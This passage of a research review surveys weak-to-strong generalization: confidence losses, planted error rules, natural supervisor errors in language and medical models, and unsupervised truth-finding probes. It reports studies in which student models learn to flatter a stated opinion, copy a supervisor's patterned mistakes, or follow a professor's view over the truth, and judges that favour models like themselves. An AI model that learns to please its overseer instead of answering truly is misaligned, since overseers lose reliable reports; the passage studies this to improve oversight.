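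Burns and colleagues started with α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training, and until then a fully certain weak label outweighs the student's own answer. The student therefore first learns from its supervisor which task to do, then relies mostly on its own answers.

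This schedule should work best if the student learns the intended rule before the error rule, as it often does when the errors come from a weak model. If the student has already learned an easy error rule by the time its own answers start to dominate, the extra term could reinforce the errors. The evidence is mixed, since Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss can still help when errors are easy to imitate.

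The threshold t also brings in outside information. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of the items in each batch count as "yes", which is correct on average because their datasets contain roughly equal numbers of each answer. This balancing had little or no effect on the results in most cases, but it made a significant difference in a few settings. For unbalanced data, they say developers should estimate the proportion from the weak model's predictions. If those predictions are skewed, the threshold will be skewed too. For example, if half of all essays are sound but a grader passes only 20% because she fails every long one, a threshold based on her labels would count only 20% as sound.

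The confidence loss worked best when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The loss lowered student-supervisor agreement mainly on items the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels.

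The confidence loss also made the choice of stopping point less important. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, choosing when to stop with correct answers instead of weak labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points under ordinary training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later got more modest results when it repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, on 21 language datasets. Most of the training changes it tried, including other loss functions and probe-based methods, gave negative results. Only a variant of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

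### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

Burns and colleagues also tested a case in which imitating the supervisor takes no skill, as an extreme version of a superhuman model that is very good at imitating people. They ended every prompt with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same text with "incorrect", depending on the weak model's prediction. The student could match the weak labels by repeating the judgement in the prompt.

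Almost no weak-to-strong generalization remained. The average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. If the supervisor is right on 70% of the items and the ceiling is 90%, these averages mean gains of 0.04 and about 0.9 percentage points. The confidence loss still produced real gains on several tasks, but they varied a lot, with a reported spread of ±0.108 around the average.

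This result fits the idea that the effect of the confidence loss depends on which rule the student learns first. A student can probably learn to repeat the stated opinion within a few training steps, long before the loss gives much weight to its own answers. By then, its answers mostly match the supervisor's, so rewarding confidence does little to change them.

The weak labels came from the weak model, as in the original tasks. The experiment planted an easy way to predict them, so it isolates the effect of making the supervisor's errors easy to simulate. In practice, a student would have to infer what its supervisor thinks from less direct evidence, and would sometimes be wrong. Real models should therefore fall somewhere between this extreme and the original tasks, but the experiment does not show where.

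The added sentence also resembles a user stating an opinion and asking for a reply. The label matched that opinion on every item, so training never rewarded a correct answer over a flattering one. The experiment therefore does not test whether a student learns to flatter a supervisor whose labels sometimes reward flattery and sometimes reward the truth.

### Looking where the two rules disagree

Overall accuracy cannot show whether a student has learned an error rule. Testing for this requires items on which the intended rule and the error rule give different answers. On all other items, a student that follows the error rule will score at least as well as one that follows the intended rule.

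Suppose a grader fails every long essay and also ticks the wrong box now and then. Among 1,000 test essays, 100 are both long and sound, and she fails all of them. On the other 900 essays, she makes 200 random slips. The long, sound essays are the error-rule items, because the intended rule passes them and the error rule fails them. A long essay that is unsound does not help to distinguish the rules, since both of them fail it. Two students trained on this grader's labels might score as follows:

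| | All 1,000 essays | 100 long, sound essays | Other 900 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 70% | 0% | 78% |
| Student A | 80% | 10% | 88% |
| Student B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ceiling | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both students are 80% accurate, and both have a PGR of (80 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.5. But student A has learned the error rule, since it fails 90 of the 100 long, sound essays. It matches student B's overall accuracy only because it averages out nearly all of the grader's random errors. Student B makes more errors than A on the other essays, but it does no worse on long, sound essays than on the rest.

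Student-supervisor agreement is more informative than accuracy, but it still combines patterned and random errors. If the students' mistakes on the other 900 essays are unrelated to the grader's random mistakes, student A agrees with about 114 of the grader's 300 wrong marks (38%) and student B with about 60 (20%). Student A repeated 90% of the patterned mistakes and, by coincidence, 12% of the random ones, but the 38% figure alone would suggest that it copied a moderate share of both.

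A low score on the error-rule items does not by itself show that the student learned the rule, because those items might be harder. To check, researchers can compare the student with the ceiling model on the same items, and with a student trained on labels that contain the same number of random errors. In the table, the ceiling model scores 90% on the long, sound essays, so difficulty does not explain student A's 10%.

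A test like this requires knowing the error rule. Researchers who planted the rule can pick out the relevant items exactly, but those working with natural labels have to guess possible rules, such as a preference for short answers, and test them one at a time. They also need correct answers for the relevant items, although a few hundred may be enough.

An experiment by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, shows the value of splitting the test items. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For every question that contained a word or symbol such as "percent", "%", "ratio" or "fraction", they multiplied the correct final answer by 1.25. They left all other answers unchanged. Questions with altered answers made up 40% of the 2,910 training examples.

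Before this stage, the model answered 67% of the affected type of test question correctly and 77% of the others. After 8,000 training steps, it answered 6% of the affected type correctly and 70% of the others. The affected type made up 207 of the 1,319 questions, so overall accuracy fell only from about 75% to about 60%. A developer who saw only the overall figure might conclude that the model had become somewhat worse at maths in general. The training loss dropped from 0.237 to 0.007 because the model was matching its labels almost perfectly.

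The rule was unusually easy to learn because the altered solutions spelled it out. Zhang and colleagues kept the original working and added a line that stated the scaling rule and carried out the calculation. They wrote these solutions themselves instead of taking them from a weaker model, and they did not run a comparison with the same number of random wrong answers. That comparison would help explain the seven-point drop in accuracy on the other questions, which could have come from the rule spreading to them or from the long fine-tuning itself. The accuracy figures also do not show how many of the wrong answers were exactly 1.25 times too large, which would be the most direct evidence that the model had learned the rule.

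In a second version, the labels depended partly on the student. After 200 steps on the altered answers, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer all the affected training questions every 500 steps. Each time, they reconsidered the labels for about a fifth of the questions, choosing whichever solution, correct or altered, was closer to the model's answer. If the answer was far from both, they left the label alone. A student that kept giving correct answers could therefore have restored correct labels, but the model's accuracy on the affected test questions fell from 31% after 200 steps to 13% after 1,700. By the first update, the model was already answering most of these questions incorrectly, so its answers would often have confirmed the altered labels.

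### Planted errors in newer studies

The experiments by Burns and colleagues were limited to models from 2023 and short tasks with yes-or-no answers. They planted each rule at a weak model's error rate and did not report how the results change when patterned errors become rarer. According to the theory, a student needs more examples before a rarer error rule is worth learning. The planted rules depended on prompt length or on the ceiling model's confidence, and none rewarded flattery. Studies from 2025 and 2026 fill some of these gaps.

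*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares two kinds of label error at the same error rate. One of its tasks is to sort questions into twelve topics. The researchers fine-tuned a text classifier called Laya on 2,818 examples after replacing a share of the correct labels. In one version, they chose the wrong topics at random. In the other, each wrong label was the topic that models trained on clean data most often confused with the correct one, so mislabelled questions about logging in were marked as questions about passwords.

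With 20% of the labels wrong, random errors lowered Laya's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and confusable errors lowered it by 7.4. A much simpler classifier that uses only word frequencies lost 6.9 and 10.1 points on the same labels. Laya therefore lost less accuracy than the simple classifier with both kinds of error, but its advantage was smaller with confusable errors (2.7 points) than with random ones (3.5 points).

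Each of Laya's results comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. A 20% error rate is also high for this task, because an independent language model disagreed with the correct labels on only 3.5% of the held-out items. The researchers corrupted correct labels directly, so this study, like that of Zhang and colleagues, does not use a weak model as the supervisor.

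*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) comes closer to weak-to-strong training, because it plants the errors one step earlier, in the weak model's training data. The weak model learns from human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies, and its judgements then serve as labels for a strong model. The researchers flipped the preference labels on pairs of harmful and harmless replies that a reward model had scored very differently, and trained the weak model on data that included these pairs.

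The CW-PO training method remained stable when the weak model's data was mildly unbalanced or noisy. When the data was highly biased or contained deliberately flipped pairs, the weak model passed its bias on to the strong model and performance fell. In the tests with unbalanced data, the performance of a rival method, WS-DPO, varied considerably more depending on how closely the mix of data used to train the weak model matched the goal the researchers were testing for.

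The weak model must learn an error planted in the human data before the strong model can learn it from the weak model's labels. If the flips had been random, the weak model could have averaged many of them out before it labelled anything. But a consistent preference for harmful replies is a pattern that both models can learn, so neither round of training removes it.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* also gives the supervisor biased training data, but changes the balance between groups instead of flipping labels. For example, most photographs of cows might show them in pastures and most photographs of camels might show them in deserts, with the opposite pairings forming the minority group. The researchers varied the minority group's share in both the correctly labelled data used to train the weak supervisor and the unlabelled data that the supervisor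 then labelled for the student.

They proved, for a simplified regression model, that the student always outperforms its teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform its teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. For instance, if the minority makes up 10% of the teacher's data, the squared difference is nine times as large when the minority makes up 40% of the student's data as when it makes up 20%. Experiments on several image benchmarks, with ten pairs of teacher and student models, supported the theory. The results may not carry over from these image classifiers to language models, which could have learned much more about the intended task before fine-tuning.

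Researchers have also planted flattery in training signals that do not come from a weaker model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) links the phrase "Yes, you are right." to correct answers, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a flattering phrase to part of a human preference dataset. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) simulates a suggestible evaluator who rewards a model for accepting a user's wrong sum. When the evaluator is suggestible enough, accepting the sum earns more reward than correcting it.

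No published study appears to have planted a flattery rule in the labels that a weak language model gives to a stronger one and compared it with random errors at the same rate. Researchers could do this with existing methods. They could add a user's opinion to each question, as Burns and colleagues did, but make the opinion independent of the weak label on most items. On a chosen share of the items where the opinion is wrong, they would change the label to match it. In a second set of labels, they would flip the same number at random. They would then measure how often the student trained on each set accepts a wrong opinion on new questions that the ceiling model answers correctly.

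## The errors that real weak models make

Researchers don't know in advance which of a real weak model's mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn and which look random to it. Burns and colleagues therefore describe weak-to-strong training as an especially difficult form of debiasing, because most debiasing methods assume researchers have already identified the bias.

### What students copy from ordinary weak models

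When Burns and colleagues trained students on a weak supervisor's labels without any correction, student-supervisor agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This was true for language tasks, chess puzzles and chatbot preferences, and for models of every size. The students must therefore have shared some of their supervisors' mistakes.

The students did not necessarily copy those mistakes, because some questions are hard for both models, and two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always give the same answer. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. On chatbot preferences, students that were only slightly larger than their supervisors usually kept improving throughout training. Much larger students often improved at first, then became less accurate well before they had seen every training example once. They had little chance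 to memorise individual labels, so they must have learned something from the weak labels that also affected their answers to new items. Difficulty does not explain the decline either, because these students had answered more of the test items correctly earlier in training.

Burns and colleagues compared each student's best point during training, judged by correct answers, with its final state. On language tasks, stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the final state and about 10 points over stopping where the weak labels suggested. The latter difference was larger when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. On chatbot preferences, the gain over the final state was about 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling of 90%, 15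 points of PGR equal three points of accuracy.

Burns and colleagues were surprised that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, because larger students had more capacity to imitate and were trained to do so without early stopping. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data, and cite similar findings from earlier distillation research.

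A simpler possible explanation is that larger students know more of the answers. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right, so larger students would repeat fewer mistakes even if they were just as inclined to copy. Size also did not help everywhere. In chess, PGR fell as students grew while the supervisor stayed the same, and it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors.

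### Mistakes on hard items

A weak supervisor probably makes most of its mistakes on hard items, so difficulty predicts where its labels are wrong, but not necessarily whether they favour the wrong answer overall. If the supervisor guesses at random on hard yes-or-no questions, about half of those labels are right, and on average they push the student neither towards the truth nor away from it. On trick questions, the supervisor is wrong more often than right, so its labels push the student towards the wrong answer.

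Burns and colleagues describe a version of the problem that they call easy-to-hard generalization, in which the supervisor reliably labels a set of easy examples and the hard examples have no labels. This setup treats the supervisor's failure on hard items as a known systematic error and removes it by leaving those items out of training. The student then has no mistakes to copy, but any rule that matches the truth on easy items fits its training data perfectly, whatever the rule does on hard items. The reporter that Christiano and colleagues describe is in the same situation, because a human simulator would fit its training data as well as a direct translator would.

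Easy-to-hard training also requires someone to know which items are hard for the supervisor. Code reviewers who consistently overlook one type of security hole do not find code containing it hard to review, so they would include that code among the easy examples and confidently label it safe.

### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

A student can correct its supervisor only if it has some knowledge that the supervisor lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how much this matters by measuring how similar the two models' mistakes are before training. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right:

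CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, models that are 80% and 70% accurate would both be right on 56% of items and both wrong on 6%, so they would agree on 62% by chance. If they actually agree on 81%, CAPA is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.5. CAPA is 0 when their mistakes overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative when they overlap less.

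CAPA uses the models' probabilities, not only their final answers. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, their final answers differ but their probabilities are nearly identical. CAPA counts their agreement on this item as about 0.5 instead of zero. On multiple-choice questions, it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues paired each of four weak models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three strong models (7 to 9 billion). They trained the 12 pairs with the confidence loss on 15 of the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong experiments. The more similar the two models in a pair were before training, the less the strong student's accuracy improved, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement.

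Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts far behind its supervisor is unlike it and has a lot to gain. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but explains only about 12% of the remaining variation. They also caution that the correlation does not establish that dissimilarity causes the gains. Testing this would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. CAPA predicts gains before training, whereas misfit, the quantity in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, is only known afterwards.

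On average across the 180 training runs, the students were 75.1% accurate before training and 82.5% after it. Their supervisors were 79.2% accurate and the ceiling was 86.3%, so the averages correspond to a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46. Goel and colleagues then looked separately at the items on which the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed:

| Test items | Student's accuracy | How often the student gave the supervisor's answer |
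|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, ceiling model right | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Supervisor right, ceiling model wrong | 42.2% | 42.2% |

The last column follows from the accuracies, because the tasks have only two possible answers. In the first row, when the strong model could have answered correctly, the student still gave the supervisor's wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. This is a better estimate of copying than overall agreement because it leaves out the items that were too hard for the strong model. It may still be slightly too high, since two training runs of the same model never agree completely.

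The second row shows that students also learned correct answers that the ceiling model missed. They followed their supervisor more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which pure imitation would not produce. An ideal student would be right wherever either the supervisor or the ceiling model was, and Goel and colleagues put this higher ceiling at 89.2%. They also found that students returned to their original answers more often on new items than on training items, so part of what the students had learned did not carry over.

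If supervisor and student come to make the same mistakes, neither can correct the other's. They would also disagree less, so comparing their answers would reveal little. Goel and colleagues found signs of such a trend among 130 openly available models, using two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

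This result applies to models of similar accuracy, whereas weak-to-strong training pairs a strong model with a much weaker one. It is most relevant to developers who use one advanced model to supervise another or have several advanced models check each other's labels.

Goel and colleagues also found a natural supervisor-favouring error. They asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. All nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, their actual accuracies were 41% and 51%. A judge like this passes wrong answers that it would have given itself, so a student trained on its scores would be rewarded for sharing its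 mistakes. The experiment covered only scoring, not training.

### A biased supervisor and the data it labels

Researchers can sometimes work out where a natural error comes from. Liu, Dong and Lei discuss the example of photographs of cows in pastures in their paper *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They write η_ℓ for the share of minority examples, such as a cow in a desert, in the supervisor's training data, and η_u for their share in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student.

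In their regression model, supervisor and student can both represent the truth, but the supervisor's representation mixes the subject with the background more heavily. In the simplest case, the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and there is plenty of unlabelled data. Apart from a factor common to both, their errors are then:

supervisor's error = k + m(η_t − η_ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + m(η_u − η_ℓ)²

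Here η_t is the minority share in the test data, k (at least 2) measures how heavily the supervisor mixes subject and background, and m measures how far apart the two groups lie in its representation. Suppose k = 5 and m = 100, with 40% minority examples in the supervisor's training data and 50% in the test data. The supervisor's error is 5 + 100 × 0.1² = 6. The student's error depends on the unlabelled data:

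| Minority share in the unlabelled data | Student's error | Supervisor's error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 6 |
| 20% | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 |

The mix of cases matters because the supervisor's labels are, on average, most reliable on a mix like the one it learned from. A student that cannot represent the background as the supervisor does learns the supervisor's average answer for the unlabelled data, so it is least accurate when that data is least like the supervisor's training data. If the two models represent the background similarly, the student also learns some of the supervisor's dependence on it, and the gain shrinks.

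The supervisor in this theorem makes mistakes because it has too few labels and those labels are noisy. With unlimited correct data, it would learn the truth, so the theorem does not cover a supervisor with a permanent blind spot, such as the grader who always fails long essays.

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the theory with five pretrained image models, keeping each model's representation fixed and training only a final classification layer. Of their four benchmarks, Waterbirds links types of bird to land or water backgrounds, BFFHQ links a person's age to their gender, and ImageNet-9 links objects to their usual backgrounds. They built the fourth, BG-COCO, by placing cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In the original training data, minority examples make up 5% of Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% of BFFHQ and none of ImageNet-9.

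When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, adding minority examples to the unlabelled data increased the student's gain over the supervisor. When the supervisor had learned from the original, skewed data, the student outperformed it on all four benchmarks if the unlabelled data was equally skewed, but balancing the unlabelled data reduced the gain. The skewed supervisor was the same in both cases, so the smaller gain means that the students trained on balanced data were less accurate. These results suggest that a developer who tries to compensate for a supervisor's bias by giving it a balanced set of examples to label can make the student less accurate.

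Liu, Dong and Lei also proposed a remedy that does not require anyone to know which examples belong to the minority. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep only the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on their weak labels. The second round replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with generalized cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. For any q above 0, the loss cannot exceed 1/q. With q = 0.5, a weak label that the student considers 99% likely to be wrong has a loss of 1.8, compared with 4.6 under ordinary cross-entropy (with natural logarithms). A wrong label therefore has less influence on a student that confidently disagrees with it.

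The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair, benchmark and type of imbalance. The mean relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21%. In the other three combinations, where average accuracy did not improve, a biased supervisor labelled balanced data.

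Separate tests of the remedy's two parts show that the selection step matters more in that setting. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the benchmark, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most one point. The selection tends to discard minority examples, which brings the data closer to the mix that the supervisor learned from. The student's confidence is useful here because it reflects the kind of image that the supervisor labels well. But a student that had learned to fail every long essay would be confident about those essays too, so the selection would keep its mistakes.

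### Medical images: natural errors against random flips

In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) ran a rate-matched comparison on a real model's mistakes. Their supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a medical model that labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "malignant" and "benign". Their students were smaller networks, pretrained on everyday photographs, that learned from BiomedCLIP's labels and 10 to 1,000 expert labels. For comparison, they trained the same students on correct labels randomly corrupted at BiomedCLIP's error rate.

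The students are smaller than their supervisor, so this is not weak-to-strong training in the usual sense, although students with enough expert labels outperform BiomedCLIP. The scores are AUC values, which give the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Task | Error rate | Weak labels | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors |
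|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM | Cancer or no cancer in a tissue sample | 27.2% | 50,000 | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| ISIC 2019 | One of eight skin diagnoses | 20.5% | 5,000 | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Fifteen yes-or-no labels per X-ray | 28.3% | 5,000 | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

PCAM gives the cleanest comparison, because each image has a single yes-or-no label and both answers are equally common. For the same number of expert labels, AUC was 0.09 to 0.11 lower with natural errors than with random ones. Ten expert labels plus 50,000 randomly corrupted labels worked better than 1,000 expert labels alone. Adding 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP was worth between 50 and 100 expert labels.

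The students had learned BiomedCLIP's mistakes as if they were a rule. BiomedCLIP's AUC on PCAM is about 0.84, and six students with 8 to 89 million parameters all scored between 0.841 and 0.865 when they had few expert labels. Adding weak labels made good students worse. A student with 5,000 expert labels scored 0.970 without weak labels, 0.954 with 1,000 and 0.874 with 50,000.

On ISIC 2019, natural errors lowered performance by 0.075 to 0.195. Xu and colleagues also tried generalized cross-entropy on this dataset. With 1,000 expert labels and 5,000 weak ones, it raised AUC from 0.624 to 0.731, but training on the expert labels alone gave 0.854. With 100 expert labels or fewer, it did not help.

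On the chest X-rays, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher than students trained on random errors. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to how rare the diseases are, since each appears in only 0.2% to 17.7% of the X-rays. If 100 of 5,000 patients have a disease, random flips leave about 72 of them with a positive label but also give one to about 1,390 of the 4,900 patients without it, so about 95% of the positive labels are false. BiomedCLIP only judges whether an X-ray looks abnormal, and the researchers copied that one answer to all 15 labels. Most of the diseases are more common in abnormal X-rays, so the copied answer still carries some information about them.

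The results for individual labels mostly support this explanation. With 100 expert labels, the students' AUC for fluid in the lungs (edema) was 0.799 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.592 with random errors. One of the 15 labels, "No Finding", means the X-ray is healthy, so copying "abnormal" to it gives the opposite of the truth. More than half of the X-rays have this label, so random flips would not overwhelm its correct labels. The students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUC of 0.284 on it, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The explanation does not fit hernia, for which these students' AUC was 0.459.

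However, BiomedCLIP's labels probably do not contain more information about each disease than the randomly flipped ones, contrary to what Xu and colleagues propose. The 28.3% is BiomedCLIP's error rate at telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones, and Xu and colleagues do not report its error rate for each disease. If it is equally accurate on normal and abnormal X-rays, it calls about 48% of all X-rays abnormal. That label, copied to a disease that affects 2% of patients, would be wrong almost half the time, compared with 28.3% for random flips. The two sets of labels would not have matching error rates for that disease, and training on BiomedCLIP's labels would have given the better result despite their extra errors.

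The number of labels is a better explanation. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on X-rays with only 5,000 weak labels, a tenth of the number they used for PCAM. A student can learn one rule, "this X-ray looks abnormal", from that many labels, but it needs far more to find 15 rare diseases among random errors. Random flips below 50% average out given enough labels, but 5,000 may be too few. With many more, random errors may again be less harmful.

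The students learned BiomedCLIP's answers on the X-rays too. Their AUC stayed between 0.619 and 0.627 whether they had 50 expert labels or 1,000, and BiomedCLIP's labels alone allow about 0.620. A student with 1,000 expert labels and no weak labels scored 0.673. Natural errors gave better results only because the rule behind them was more useful than the little that students could learn from 5,000 noisy labels. If a developer can identify such a rule, it may also be easy to correct. Reversing BiomedCLIP's answer for "No Finding" would raise the AUC for that label from 0.284 to about 0.716, and the average over all 15 labels by about 0.03.

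### When natural errors behave like noise

Natural errors behave most like noise when the student's pretraining has taught it a lot about the task and it has trained only briefly on the weak labels. The language models in the experiments by Burns and colleagues were pretrained on a lot of text relevant to their tasks. They improved on their supervisors early in training, and larger models repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. The students in the medical study were pretrained on everyday photographs, which taught them little about tumours, so the weak labels were almost their only source of information. They matched BiomedCLIP's performance, and making them eleven times larger changed little. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that pretraining caused the different results, but the bit-counting example also predicts that prior knowledge matters.

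As the theory suggests, natural errors behave like a rule when the supervisor is wrong more often than right on a recognisable type of input, such as healthy X-rays under the label "No Finding". The experiments with balanced and unbalanced photographs show that the same supervisor can be reliable on one set of data and misleading on another, so its overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether its errors will behave this way.

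Researchers who have correct answers for part of their data can run their own rate-matched comparison to measure how much the pattern of errors matters. The X-ray results suggest matching the error rate separately for each label and each type of input, since an overall rate can hide large differences. The comparison should also use about as many labels as the real training run, because more data reduces the harm from random errors but not from patterned ones. It would measure the total harm from the pattern, but researchers would still have to find the error rule themselves.

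## Competing features and what the student still knows

After pretraining, some features of a text are more salient to a student than others, meaning that the student more readily takes them to be what it should label. If truth is the most salient feature that fits the weak labels, a short training run will probably lead the student to the intended rule. If another feature is more salient, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt, the student may learn that instead. Researchers can test salience by giving a model the task without labels and checking which feature its answers follow.

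### Looking for truth without labels

Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, had earlier worked with other colleagues on a method for finding what a model knows without using any labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes-or-no question into two opposite statements, such as "this review is positive" (x⁺) and "this review is negative" (x⁻). It runs both through the model and trains a linear probe on the activations to give each statement a probability p. The training loss for each question is:

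loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second rewards confident answers. The method assumes that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no feature of a question, some probe that tracks it has zero loss under contrast-consistent search. Suppose that half the reviews end with the word "shed" and the other half with "banana". When a review ends with "shed", a probe could give "positive" a probability of 1 and "negative" a probability of 0, and do the reverse for "banana". Both terms of the loss are then zero, though the probe's answer has nothing to do with whether the review is positive. The theorem does not show that training will find such a probe, or that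 a linear probe can express it. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran the banana and shed experiment on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points and also tried PCA and k-means, two standard methods that group activations by their largest differences. On ordinary prompts, all the methods separated positive reviews from negative ones well. When the researchers added the random words, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes sorted the texts by the added word instead, and some of the probes did so perfectly.

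In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was right or wrong at random, and described her as an expert whom everyone agrees with. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

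Alice's opinion was less explicit in another test, where the task was to identify the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice answered incorrectly only when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then answered as Alice would on company texts, though they remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means still classified the company texts correctly.

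These experiments do not prove that the probes found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matches the word at the end of the statement. They still expect the problem to affect more sophisticated methods, because a person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth, and representing many people's beliefs would help a model predict human writing. In a discussion post, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment strategies, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

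### Truth against politics, toxicity and a professor's opinion

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their salience experiments used Llama 3.1 8B before any training as an assistant. Every method scored how likely a claim was to be true.

Some methods used only prompts and compared the model's probabilities for an answer of "true" and "false". The simplest gave the model the question alone. Bootstrapped prompting had the model label a set of examples, then showed it those labelled examples while it labelled the set again, over several rounds. Other methods trained linear probes, using CCS, PCA or a set of easy examples (simple comparisons of numbers) with correct labels. Canavan and colleagues also combined CCS with the easy labels, and built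 ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, weighted either by how well the probes agreed with each other or by how well they did on the easy examples. For comparison, they ran a prompting method and a probe that had correct labels for the task itself.

Their first dataset came from GSM8K, the set of maths problems that Zhang and colleagues used. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge which was better. The researchers added an extra feature to one of the two solutions at random, so the feature was unrelated to correctness.

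| Added feature | What changed | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt added that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | The chosen solution had extra full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The chosen solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

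A ten-point drop in accuracy can mean a method followed the professor quite often. Suppose a method scores 85% on the original problems and 75% after the professor appears. The professor is right half the time, so a method that always followed him would score 50%. If the method follows him on a share s of the problems and answers the rest as accurately as before, its accuracy is (85 − 35s)%, which equals 75% when s is about 29%.

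Following the professor may still be a way of looking for truth, however, because professors are usually right about school mathematics and nothing in the prompt indicated that this one was guessing. The same problem applies to Farquhar and colleagues' expert Alice. The punctuation and tense tests avoid it because neither feature is evidence about the answer, and those tests found much smaller effects.

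In the other two datasets, the feature that competes with truth, or with the feature named in the prompt, occurs naturally in the text. LIAR contains political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. All the methods followed the prompt when it asked about political leaning, but when it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles still agreed more with the political leaning labels than with the correctness labels.

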